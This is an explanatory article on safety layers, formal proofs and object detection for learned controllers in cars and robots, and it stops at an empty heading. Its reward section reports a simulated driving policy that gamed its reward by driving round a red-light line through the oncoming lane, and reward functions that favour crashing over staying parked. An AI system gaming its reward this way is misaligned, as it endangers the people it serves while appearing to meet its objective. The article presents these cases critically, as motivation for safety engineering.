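# Object detection and safe reinforcement learning in autonomous vehicles, robot arms and other machines

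## How the detector, the learned policy and the safety layer fit together

Some cars, drones and robot arms run on a task policy, a controller that learned its behaviour from experience instead of following hand-written instructions. Engineers often add an object detector and a safety layer around it. The object detector turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser light) into a list of objects with their positions and sizes. The safety layer checks each action the task policy proposes against that list, and passes, changes or replaces the action before it reaches the motors or brakes. Researchers also call the safety layer a safety filter, a shield or a guard.

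*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) presents this design for policies that learned from images in simple simulated worlds. Large vehicle developers now describe related designs. For example, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories of a learned driving model. Waymo trains that model partly by reinforcement learning in simulation.

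### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy receives a description of the current situation, the state, and returns an action. The environment, usually a simulator, then produces the next state and a number, the reward. A policy is just the mapping from states to actions (or to probabilities over actions), and training adjusts it to make the expected total reward

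E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

as large as possible, where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. To find out which actions pay, the learner has to try some whose outcome it cannot yet predict. This is exploration.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies for the Estonian city of Tartu entirely in simulation. They used self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the moving vehicles at once. Ten times a second, the policy receives the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, the road lines and its vehicle's speed, and outputs an acceleration and a steering angle. The reward for reaching a waypoint is 0.25, and the penalty for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second is C(1 + 0.1v), where the weight C is between 0 and 1.

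With C at its maximum, a collision at 15 m/s subtracts 2.5 from the reward, as much as ten waypoints add. It also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever reward it would have collected afterwards. This penalty is large, but training maximises the sum of all the terms, so enough reward from the others can still outweigh it.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how low the price can be. They compared a trip that succeeds, a trip that crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking place. Of nine published reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash above staying parked. Knox and colleagues also asked what chance of success p would make driving and parking equally good:

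G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the total reward of a trip. With invented values of 0 for parking, 100 for success and −900 for a crash, p comes to 0.9, so the reward favours driving even when almost one trip in ten ends in a crash. None of the nine functions (one of them written for a racing game) demanded safer driving than a drunk American teenager's. The most cautious would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as that.

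If designers raise the penalty to fix this, a learner that still drives badly may end up not driving at all. Knox and colleagues think designers can avoid that outcome by starting from a decent policy or by raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

A sensible penalty does not help if the reward measures the wrong thing. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalises crossing it. One policy learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues attributed about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed to this manoeuvre.

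Good behaviour may also fail to carry over to new surroundings. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tested driving policies trained by self-play. The policies caused almost no collisions in traffic that behaved like their training partners. The collision rate was about ten times higher among cars that followed a standard rule-based driver model, and training for up to 100 billion steps did not steadily reduce it.

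Reward alone can still produce very good drivers. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or off-road incidents, and Distelzweig and colleagues credit its varied rewards with narrowing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic. But that figure is an average over simulated traffic, and a good average does not prevent any single unsafe action. Even the average is poor during training, because the policy explores by trying actions with unknown consequences. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalising unsafe actions does not guarantee safety during or after training.

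### Two meanings of safe reinforcement learning

The phrase "safe reinforcement learning" covers two rather different things. In the first, safety enters the training objective. Designers attach a cost to each undesirable event and look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit d. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, write it as

maximise E[Q_r] subject to E[Q_c] ≤ d,

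where Q_r and Q_c are the discounted totals of reward and cost. The limit need not be zero. One robot-locomotion benchmark in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) charges 1 for every step above a speed threshold and allows a total of 5 per 1,000 steps.

The usual training method multiplies the cost by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the policy is over the cost limit and falls once the policy is under it. Liu and colleagues report that when λ falls, reward dominates again, the policy drifts back over the limit, and training oscillates around it. Even if the policy settles down, the limit applies only to its average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit that a bound on expected cost does not guarantee that every run stays within it.

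The second meaning is a run-time check that blocks each unsafe action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the check as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if action a has been verified as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. Only actions with a value of 1 reach the machine, in both training and operation. Some methods fall between the first and second meanings. They restrict actions based on an estimated probability of harm, so they occasionally allow an unsafe one.

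A policy can be safe under one of these definitions and unsafe under the other, as a toy problem in *ProSh* (2025) shows. The expected cost there may not exceed 0.5, and the best policy within that limit takes the risky action half the time. A classic shield would always block that action. Calling a policy "safe" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition its designers used.

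The first approach has the advantage of needing no model of the machine or its surroundings. Krasowski and colleagues recommend it where unsafe actions do no major damage. The second needs a model that covers all the system's possible behavior relevant to safety. Designers can combine the two, but the safety layer itself belongs to the second approach.

### One cycle, with a stopped van ahead

In this example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped van in its lane. The figures are invented but realistic, and the cycle repeats every tenth of a second.

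The cameras produce an image made up of a few million brightness values, and the lidar produces a cloud of points, each recording a distance in a known direction. The object detector reduces this data to a short list of objects. One entry describes a vehicle 2 m wide and 5 m long in the middle of the lane, with its rear end 21 m ahead.

A single list contains no history. A tracker therefore matches the van's entry with entries from earlier cycles, estimates the van's velocity (here zero) from its change in position, and can keep the van on the list if the detector misses it for a cycle. The tracker then passes on the list with velocities added. The Tartu policies take a similar list, which gives each object's relative position, heading, length, width and speed. It omits the object's class because the perception software on the real car does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles.

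The task policy computes an action from the list, the raw image or both. Suppose it proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² and steer straight ahead, perhaps because its training never included a van stopped quite like this.

The safety layer takes the list, the car's own speed and the proposed action, and evaluates its safety rule, a formula that comes out true or false. A simple rule requires that the car could still stop behind the van after one more cycle. Over that cycle the car would cover 1.5 m and reach 15.2 m/s. Braking from that speed at 6 m/s² takes v²/(2 × 6), or 19.3 m, so the car needs 20.8 m in total, and the van is 21 m away. But the detected position may be wrong. If the designers assume an error of up to 0.5 m (the error bound, written ε), the car needs 21.3 m, so the safety layer rejects the action.

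The next step depends on the kind of safety layer. One kind orders full braking. Another picks the allowed action closest to the proposal, in this case an acceleration of just under 1 m/s², but a tenth of a second later only full braking will satisfy the rule. Either change counts as one intervention. *SEO* (2023) describes a steering filter that follows the same pattern with even less data. It takes the distance and angle to an obstacle, along with the proposed steering angle, and returns a corrected steering angle.

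Finally the command reaches the brakes, which take time to build up pressure. The whole delay from sensor reading to physical response is called the latency, and the next sensor reading has arrived by the time it ends. At 15 m/s, a car travels 3 m during a latency of 0.2 s. That is far more than the margin in the calculation above, so a rule for a real car has to include latency.

### Safe set, fallback and operational design domain

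The rule in the example had to account for more than the next tenth of a second, because a car 10 m behind the van at 15 m/s has not hit anything yet but needs almost 19 m to stop. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) distinguishes states that are not yet failures from the safe set, the states from which the machine can still avoid harm forever if the safety layer's assumptions hold. It defines a safe set as one that contains no failure states and that some policy can keep the machine inside once it is there.

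The fallback, the manoeuvre used when the safety layer rejects an action, can supply that policy. For the car, it is braking to a stop. The safety argument is by induction: if the fallback would work from the present state, and the safety layer allows only actions after which the fallback would still work, then it will work from every later state too. The fallback only has to remain available, so the car may never use it.

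Finding a safe set is easy, because a parked car is already in one, but finding a large one is hard. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for computing the largest possible safe set at about six continuous state variables, which is very few for a car in traffic. Most safety layers therefore use a smaller set and refuse some harmless actions. Some early self-driving prototypes, for example, gave up on merging into moderately busy motorway traffic and took the exit.

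All of this holds only within the operational design domain, the conditions (place, weather, speed, task) in which the system is meant to work and its assumptions are claimed to hold. The van calculation assumed braking at 6 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², stopping from 15 m/s takes 28 m, and the same rule would keep allowing actions until it was too late to stop in time.

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested this kind of failure in simulation. Their task policy had learned by reinforcement learning to race small cars directly from lidar scans, without an object detector. On tracks with sharper corners than those in its training, it crashed in 45 of 60 laps. With either a strict or a permissive safety layer, it never crashed. They then cut the friction from 1.05 to 0.6 without updating the safety layer's model. The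 car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive layer and in none with the strict one. A wide margin can therefore still protect a machine when the safety proof no longer applies, but this is not guaranteed. Borquez and Fisac count the perception system among the assumptions that make up the domain, so the proof depends on the detector's accuracy as well as the state of the road.

### What the division buys and what it costs

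Good driving depends on many details that a list of objects leaves out, such as a pedestrian's glance or a puddle that would make the ride less comfortable. The task policy may use the whole image to earn reward from such details, while the safety layer needs only the objects that the car must not hit. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that safety constraints are necessary but not sufficient for adequate control, and that many other aims are impossible or pointless to write as formulas. The safety model can therefore be simpler. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone's safety model can leave out the temperature and even the destination.

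A separate safety layer is useful because it can be small enough to analyse. One of the Tartu networks has 638,000 learned parameters, which is small by current standards, but nobody can tell from them what it will do in every state. The van rule has only a handful of quantities, so an engineer can prove its properties on paper. Hsu and colleagues show that the resulting guarantee holds for every possible task policy, so a team can retrain or replace the policy without redoing the proof.

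However, the safety layer's guarantee depends on the detector. If the detector fails to report the van (a miss), the list is empty, the rule is true for any acceleration, and the safety layer passes whatever the task policy proposes. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the objects on the list. Könighofer and colleagues point out more generally that a shield's guarantees are relative to its model of the world, and Hsu and colleagues note that most of the theory assumes an accurate estimate of every relevant quantity.

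A task policy that works from the raw image might still brake for a van that the detector missed, but that protection would come from the policy, about which nobody has proved anything. If the policy works from the same list of detected objects as the safety layer, neither has any information about the van. The error bound does not help, because it allows for a van half a metre from its detected position, and the missed van has no detected position.

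## Writing the safety rule and proving it

A safety rule starts as a hazard described in plain words, such as "the car hits a stationary object". Before a safety layer can use it, the hazard must be written as a formula over quantities known at the moment of decision. For the stopped van, the quantities are the measured gap d, the error bound ε, the car's speed v, the proposed acceleration a, the braking strength B that the car can rely on, and the interval T until the next decision.

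### The braking rule

Suppose the car carries out the proposed action for one interval and then brakes as hard as it can. During the interval it covers vT + aT²/2, and its speed becomes v + aT. Braking from a speed u takes u/B seconds at an average speed of u/2, which makes u²/(2B) metres. The whole manoeuvre ends short of the van if

d − ε > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B).

The left side is the smallest possible true gap if the detector's error is at most ε. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) derived the same distance for wheeled robots in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*.

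Take v = 15 m/s, B = 6 m/s², T = 0.1 s and a measured gap of 21 m, this time with an error bound of 1 m. Three proposals then come out like this:

| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Covered in the interval (m) | Braking distance afterwards (m) | Gap needed, including ε (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.510 | 19.253 | 21.763 | refused |
| 0 | 1.500 | 18.750 | 21.250 | refused |
| −1 | 1.495 | 18.501 | 20.996 | allowed |

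So the car may not accelerate or even hold its speed. Slowing at 1 m/s² passes with 4 mm to spare.

The squared term makes the rule account for what happens after the next step. Without it, the car could hold its speed until the gap was only 1.5 m, and would then crash at 14.4 m/s even under full braking.

Mitsch and colleagues show that the formula gives too short a distance when the machine would stop before the interval ends, which makes v + aT negative. For example, if a robot moves at 1 m/s, decides once a second and proposes to slow at 2 m/s², it stops after 25 cm. With B still at 6, the formula gives 8 cm, because it treats the robot as rolling backwards for the second half of the interval. In such cases the right side has to be the stopping distance, −v²/(2a).

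### Proving it for every sequence of actions

To show that the rule will hold after a thousand decisions in a row, and not just in the three cases in the table, the proof needs an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that no allowed step can make false. Here the invariant is that the true gap is larger than v²/(2B), meaning that the car could still stop in time if it braked now.

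Hunt and colleagues list three things a prover must establish. First, the invariant must hold at the start, which it does for a parked car with any gap. Second, it must imply safety, which it does because a gap larger than a stopping distance is larger than zero. Third, one round of deciding and moving must preserve it.

A little algebra shows that the gap stays longer than the stopping distance. If a car moving at speed v brakes at its full rate B for t seconds, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink by vt − Bt²/2, so the margin between them stays the same. The rule allows anything milder than full braking only if the gap at the end of the interval will exceed the stopping distance from the new speed. Checking the end is enough because the distance travelled plus the distance still needed to stop never decreases during the interval.

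This is also why full braking needs no test. With a = −B, the right side of the rule reduces to v²/(2B), so the rule becomes the invariant. The measured gap may fluctuate between cycles and make even full braking look inadequate, but the true gap is still long enough.

For one car on a straight road an engineer can do all this on paper. Once there are curves, moving obstacles and several sources of error, the algebra gets long and mistakes are easy to miss. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, meaning systems that mix separate decisions with continuous motion. Its language, differential dynamic logic, expresses the safety claim as

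init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. In the formula, "init" means that the train can still stop in time, and "safe" means that its position x is at most e. The program "ctrl" either brakes or, if the test allows it, accelerates. The program "plant" then moves the train according to x′ = v and v′ = a for at most T seconds. The star means that the two programs repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the train can stop in time at the start, it never passes e, whichever permitted actions it takes and however long it runs.

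The formula contains no learned policy, so the proof covers any policy that makes only permitted choices. Feng and colleagues enforce those choices by turning the test in "ctrl" into a run-time check that overrides the learned policy. The proof also leaves B and T as symbols, so it holds for every value of both.

According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the soundness of the KeYmaera X prover depends on under 2,000 lines of its own code. But KeYmaera X sends questions of real arithmetic to Mathematica or Z3, which are far larger programs, so a proof also relies on their answers. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the method to real driving software, a controller from the open-source Autoware system.

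Rules that are easy to prove can be stricter than necessary. Mitsch and colleagues first bounded their robot's curved path with a square, which made the arithmetic manageable. A robot that drives at 4 m/s around a circle about 2 m in circumference, and makes a decision once a second, never gets more than 0.64 m from where it started. Under the square bound, it still had to allow for 4 m of travel. To remove the unneeded margin, they had to write and prove a second condition based on the distance from the obstacle to the circle.

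### What the proof leaves to be shown

All of these proofs are about models. Mitsch and colleagues point out that verification can show that a model contains no bugs, but not whether it is realistic.

A prover doesn't check whether a formula describes the intended situation, so a person has to. The introductory example in Hunt and colleagues' paper contains the braking rule, but as printed it measures the gap as the machine's position minus the obstacle's. Since the machine moves in the positive direction, this puts the obstacle behind it. A prover would still accept the formula, because a machine that only drives forward never hits anything behind it.

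Even with the signs put right, the safety theorem in the same work needs four assumptions:

- The detector places every safety-relevant object within ε of its true position.
- The machine starts in a safe state, and after any series of safe actions it has at least one safe action left.
- The model of motion includes everything that the machine and its surroundings can really do.
- The model of the controller likewise includes everything the controller can do.

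Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild, which seems fair for their simple simulated worlds. On a road, the assumption about the detector is the hard one to meet, because it covers *every* object. Mitsch and colleagues proved that their rule still guarantees safety with position errors of less than ε if the designer adds ε to the required distance, but a single missed object makes the assumption false.

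The machine can check some of the other assumptions while it runs. Hunt and colleagues distinguish a controller monitor, which checks whether the proof allows an action, from a model monitor, which checks whether the result is one the model allows. Suppose a car brakes from 15 m/s and the model assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the speed should be 14.4 m/s. If it is 14.6 m/s, the brakes are delivering only 4 m/s² and the proof no longer applies. This warning comes late, because the car chose its current gap on the assumption that it could brake at 6 m/s². Hunt and colleagues used only the controller monitor, so their system would not have detected the problem.

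Designers can also start with weaker assumptions. In another version of the train example, Feng and colleagues leave the effect of the brakes partly unknown. The safety layer begins with a cautious estimate of the braking strength and relaxes it using measurements of the actual acceleration. Their proof requires that any state classed as safe remains so as knowledge of the brakes improves. The guarantee becomes probabilistic because it relies on noisy measurements.

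### Moving traffic and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The rule so far assumes a stationary obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues also treat obstacles that may move in any direction at speeds up to V. They add the distance such an obstacle could travel before the robot stops, which is V(T + (v + aT)/B). The car above, holding 15 m/s until it brakes, takes 2.6 s to stop, so a pedestrian who might walk at 2 m/s adds 5.2 m, and a vehicle that might approach at 15 m/s adds 39 m.

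This rule assumes very little about others, so it guarantees only that the robot will have stopped before any collision. It would be unworkable on a motorway, where the robot would have to allow for the car ahead turning round and driving at it.

To drive in traffic, a car has to assume that other drivers behave within limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) tried to write those limits down in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They developed their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it, so they aimed only for a car that never causes an accident. RSS formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility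 is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a_accel is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes at b_max at most. The first three terms are the braking rule again, with the longest response and the worst acceleration filled in. The last term is new. It credits the rear car with the distance the front car needs for its own stop.

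Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, give figures for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it might accelerate at 0.3 g, where g is 9.81 m/s². It then brakes at 0.6 g or more, while the front car brakes at 1 g at most. During the response time, the rear car covers 12.5 m at its initial speed and up to 0.4 m more by accelerating. It then needs up to 59.5 m to stop. Subtracting the front car's minimum stopping distance of 31.9 m gives a safe following distance of 40.5 m. Without that subtraction, it would be 72.4 m.

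When the distance falls below d_min, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder, starting within ρ seconds, until the distance is safe again. This is known in RSS as the proper response. The proof is an induction much like the one for the van. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the same distance condition and response as a safety layer. A switch transfers control from the ordinary driving software to a simple controller when the condition fails, and returns it once the condition holds with some margin.

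The guarantee holds only if the front car does not brake harder than b_max and does not reverse. It also requires b_min to be smaller than b_max, which is easy to overlook. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) state this condition in *Slow Down, Move Over*, where they prove the distance rule in KeYmaera X. They also prove that any shorter distance permits a collision.

Koopman and colleagues give an example where the condition does not hold. If the front car brakes at only 0.3 g and the rear car at 0.6 g, the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. But the rear car would hit the front car before both had stopped. Their corrected formula, which also accounts for the cars' positions before they stop, gives a safe distance of 2.2 m.

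The more serious criticism concerns the numbers that go into the formula. Nobody on the road knows the front car's b_max, which depends on its tyres, its brakes and even its driver's leg strength. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that if b_max is set too low, the proof fails whenever the front car brakes harder, but if it is set to infinity, every car ahead counts as a standing obstacle and traffic stops flowing. The rear car's own braking is uncertain too. On ice that allows only 0.05 g of braking, Koopman and colleagues' following distance of 40.5 m becomes 695 m, which is too long for a car to keep in summer as well.

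Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. These values would define what a driver is entitled to assume about others. That settles who is to blame for a crash, but the car in front can still brake harder than the rule assumes.

Koopman and colleagues, with funding from Mobileye's parent company Intel, instead divide the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat and dry" or "steep with ice", and prove the rule for the worst case within each. The uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right small domain. They concede that this can look like shuffling uncertainty around. It still helps, because it separates the proof from the car's choice of domain, which engineers can test. But the perception system must now also recognise ice before the car drives onto it.

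The safety rule doesn't cover some events, whatever numbers are chosen for it. For example, a boulder may stop the front car instantly, or the front car may swerve aside and reveal a much slower car close ahead.

### Hazards that are not about distance

Everything above is a statement about positions and speeds. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) observes that safety often includes obeying traffic rules as well as avoiding collisions.

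When a row of cones closes a lane, the detector may report every cone perfectly, and the braking rule will keep the car from hitting any of them. But the rule will also let the car drive through a four-metre gap between two cones into the closed lane, because nothing is in the way yet. The same rule treats a police officer with a raised hand as a pedestrian at a certain position, so it lets the car pass at a safe distance. Manufacturers have recalled driverless cars over failures of this general kind.

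Temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, can express the missing rule that whenever an officer signals stop, the car stays out of the junction until the officer signals go. Krasowski wrote marine traffic rules in temporal logic and used them to restrict policies that learned by reinforcement learning to steer ships on the open sea. Those rules depend largely on where other vessels are and how they move. The difficulty with the officer rule is that it depends on whether a person is signalling stop, which distance measurements can't establish. If the perception software misreads the gesture, the error can't be measured in metres, so there is no ε to add. The proof would still be valid, but its main assumption would be that the software reads gestures correctly.

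Adding rules also creates the risk that they conflict. RSS is designed to avoid this for following distances. Each car ahead sets an upper limit on acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that just one more rule could create a conflict. If a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to brake at 4 m/s² for the car in front and accelerate at 1 m/s² for the car behind, and it couldn't do both.

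Traffic law has many such cases. An officer may wave a car through a red light, and a rule that says "never cross on red" does not allow for this. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises RSS because its rules are not written in a logic from which anyone could derive their consequences, and recasts them as obligations and permissions. A formal version lets designers look for contradictions before the car encounters them. Designers still have to decide which rule gives way, because a prover cannot settle that question of traffic and law.

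An undetected conflict between rules also undermines the collision proof, because Hunt and colleagues' theorem assumes that a safe action is always available. When two rules contradict each other, no safe action exists, and even the fallback breaks one of them.

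## Choosing what the safety layer sees and training the detector

The braking rule assumes the gap to the van is known. A real machine has to get it from sensors, and designers must decide early what form this information takes when it reaches the safety layer. The main options are a list of detected objects, an occupancy map showing which parts of space are filled, and a learned internal state that doesn't label individual objects. The choice limits which rules designers can write and affects whether a proof can use an error bound in metres.

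### Object lists and occupancy maps

An object list suits traffic rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for example, uses the type, direction and speed of the object ahead, and one list entry can hold all three. The list also suits the error bound ε, because an engineer can measure how far each detected position is from the true one. But it contains only the kinds of object that the detector was trained to report, so a mattress on the road may be missing or mislabelled.

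An occupancy map divides the surroundings into cells and marks each one as filled or free without identifying objects, so a mattress counts as an obstacle just as a wall does. *Layered Safety* (2026) builds such a map from successive point clouds. With a single cut-off, cells at the edge of an obstacle would flicker between filled and free, so the method uses hysteresis. A cell needs strong evidence to become filled and must lose much of that evidence before it counts as free again.

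To turn the map into a safety rule, Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, solve Poisson's equation, Δh = f, over the free space, with h fixed at zero on the obstacles' surfaces and f negative. The solution resembles a rubber sheet pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up between them. They use it to build a control barrier function, which is non-negative in safe states and negative in all others. An action is allowed only if it does not make this function decrease faster than a permitted rate. They demonstrated the method on four-legged and humanoid robots. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions with Local Occupancy Grid Maps*, use the equation for steady heat flow instead, and their method takes only milliseconds for a grid of 200 × 200 cells.

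A map can have an error bound too. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) treats the map as an approximation whose accuracy depends on the grid's resolution. Two points in the same 10 cm square cell can be up to 14 cm apart, so a designer might enlarge every obstacle by 14 cm plus the sensor's range error. As with the list, this doesn't help when the sensor misses an obstacle completely, because a surface that returns no lidar light still looks like free space.

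The map doesn't show what an object is, such as whether it is a plastic bag or a boulder, and it contains no velocities unless the software compares successive maps. A safety layer can check an action against both forms, using the list for traffic and the map for anything solid.

### Latent safety filters

Some accidents are hard to describe in either form. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any, and no list of boxes describes how sweets slide about in a soft bag. They trained a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an array of numbers (the latent state, z) and predicts the next latent state for each action. A second network, ℓ(z), learned from labelled images to be negative once sweets had spilled. They then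 approximated

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the latent state predicted after action a. V is negative if sweets have already spilled, or if every available action leads to a spill later. They learned V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The filter overrides any action that would take V below a small positive threshold.

In their hardware test, the task policy had learned by imitating demonstrations in which the bag was sealed. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed on two kinds of M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance and can prevent only outcomes the world model can predict.

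World models also produce false predictions. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the world model is given an unfamiliar situation and predicts that the robot will jump from danger to safety. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with the next observation and makes the filter more cautious when the errors grow. This comparison does not help if the sensors never measure the relevant quantity. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot that must avoid overheating food but has only a colour camera.

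The latent state can leave out even an obstacle in plain view. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, steered a simulated ball through a maze past a block. The controller searched for actions using a world model trained on random motion, and used no reinforcement learning or imitation. They used held-out dangerous actions to set each safety filter's threshold so that the filter would accept a new dangerous action with a probability of at most 2%.

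The filter that used the world model's own latent state accepted 1.8% of dangerous actions overall, but 15.3% of those made dangerous by the block. Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that an action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. The images showed the block, but the latent state had not retained it. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the filter distinguished the scenes in 86% of the pairs and refused about half as many safe actions.

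A latent filter can therefore have a stated bound, but the bound is a probability over actions like those in the calibration data. One cannot add a 2% probability to a braking distance, so the proof for the van does not apply here.

### A camera-only filter

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) also used no world model in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*. Their wheeled robot has one forward-facing camera. For training, they built a photorealistic simulation of each place where the robot would drive. A "teacher" filter read positions from the simulator and used control barrier functions to find the allowed action closest to the proposed one. A "student" network learned to output the same action from three recent images, the robot's speed and the proposed action.

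The student cannot react to a person it has never seen, so the teacher accounted for people only if they appeared in one of the three images. The teacher extrapolated their positions from the last sighting and left extra room in case they changed speed or direction. When Yoo and colleagues removed this extra room, the student collided with people in 15.3% of simulated trials, up from 10.8%.

They tested the student with three task policies. These are the runs that ended without a collision:

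| Task policy | Simulation, no filter | Simulation, filter | Real robot, no filter | Real robot, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 149 of 300 | 256 of 300 | 12 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Imitation of an expert planner | 185 of 300 | 266 of 300 | 16 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| ViNT, pretrained on data from many kinds of robot | 143 of 300 | 253 of 300 | 11 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| All | 477 of 900 | 775 of 900 | 39 of 90 | 71 of 90 |

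The filter takes 9.2 ms per decision on the robot's own computer. It helped all three policies, but 19 of the 90 filtered runs on the real robot still ended in a collision. Another nine ran out of time, compared with two runs that did so without the filter. Even the teacher avoided collisions in only 91.5% of simulated trials. Yoo and colleagues trained a separate student for each place and left unfamiliar places to future work.

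This usefully reduces collisions for a robot with a single cheap sensor, but it does not guarantee safety, because the student only approximates the teacher and outputs no obstacle position to which an ε could apply. The proof from the previous section requires obstacle positions, which for moving traffic usually come from an object detector.

### From an image to a list of boxes

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current camera detector. Its network first turns the image into several grids, from coarse to fine, in which each cell summarises a patch of the image. For each of the 8,400 cells, it then outputs four numbers that define a box, along with a confidence score for every class, such as "person" or "car". The score lies between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.8 cannot be taken to mean that the detector is right 80% of the time unless somebody has checked.

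Most of these candidates are background, and several may cover the same pedestrian. The traditional way to remove duplicates is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

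Duplicate removal takes time, and *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) says it can be unstable in dense scenes. If two pedestrians walk close together, it may delete one person's box as a duplicate of the other's, so the safety layer misses someone the network found. YOLO26 avoids this step by default, using a second output trained to give one box per object, up to 300 per image. The older kind of output, which still needs duplicate removal, is usually slightly more accurate.

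To train a detector, people draw boxes around the objects in many images. Training then raises the right scores and fits the predicted boxes to the drawn ones. Earlier YOLO versions could miss small objects during training because they learned about an object only from grid positions inside its box, and a distant pedestrian's box may contain none. Jocher and colleagues fix this by enlarging tiny boxes when the software selects grid positions, while still training the detector on the boxes' true size.

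Lidar detectors work in a similar way. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares models including PointPillars, which sorts lidar points into vertical columns and processes them like the pixels of an image seen from above. Its boxes are three-dimensional, so they include the distance that a braking rule needs. A camera-based system that produces flat boxes has to estimate that distance separately.

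### Fixed classes and text prompts

A standard detector outputs one score for each class in its training data, so it cannot name anything else. A text-prompted detector converts a phrase such as "traffic cone" into a list of numbers and scores each grid position by how well it matches those numbers. YOLOE-26, the text-prompted version of YOLO26, can therefore be set to detect a new class without retraining, which is useful for a robot arm that handles new products every week.

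With a text-prompted detector, someone still has to anticipate a hazard such as a mattress and name it in the prompt. The wording also affects what the detector finds, so a miss rate measured with the prompt "pedestrian" may not hold for "person". Fixed classes are easier to justify for a safety layer because a team can train and test the detector on the hazards it expects.

### Why the usual score is a poor guide

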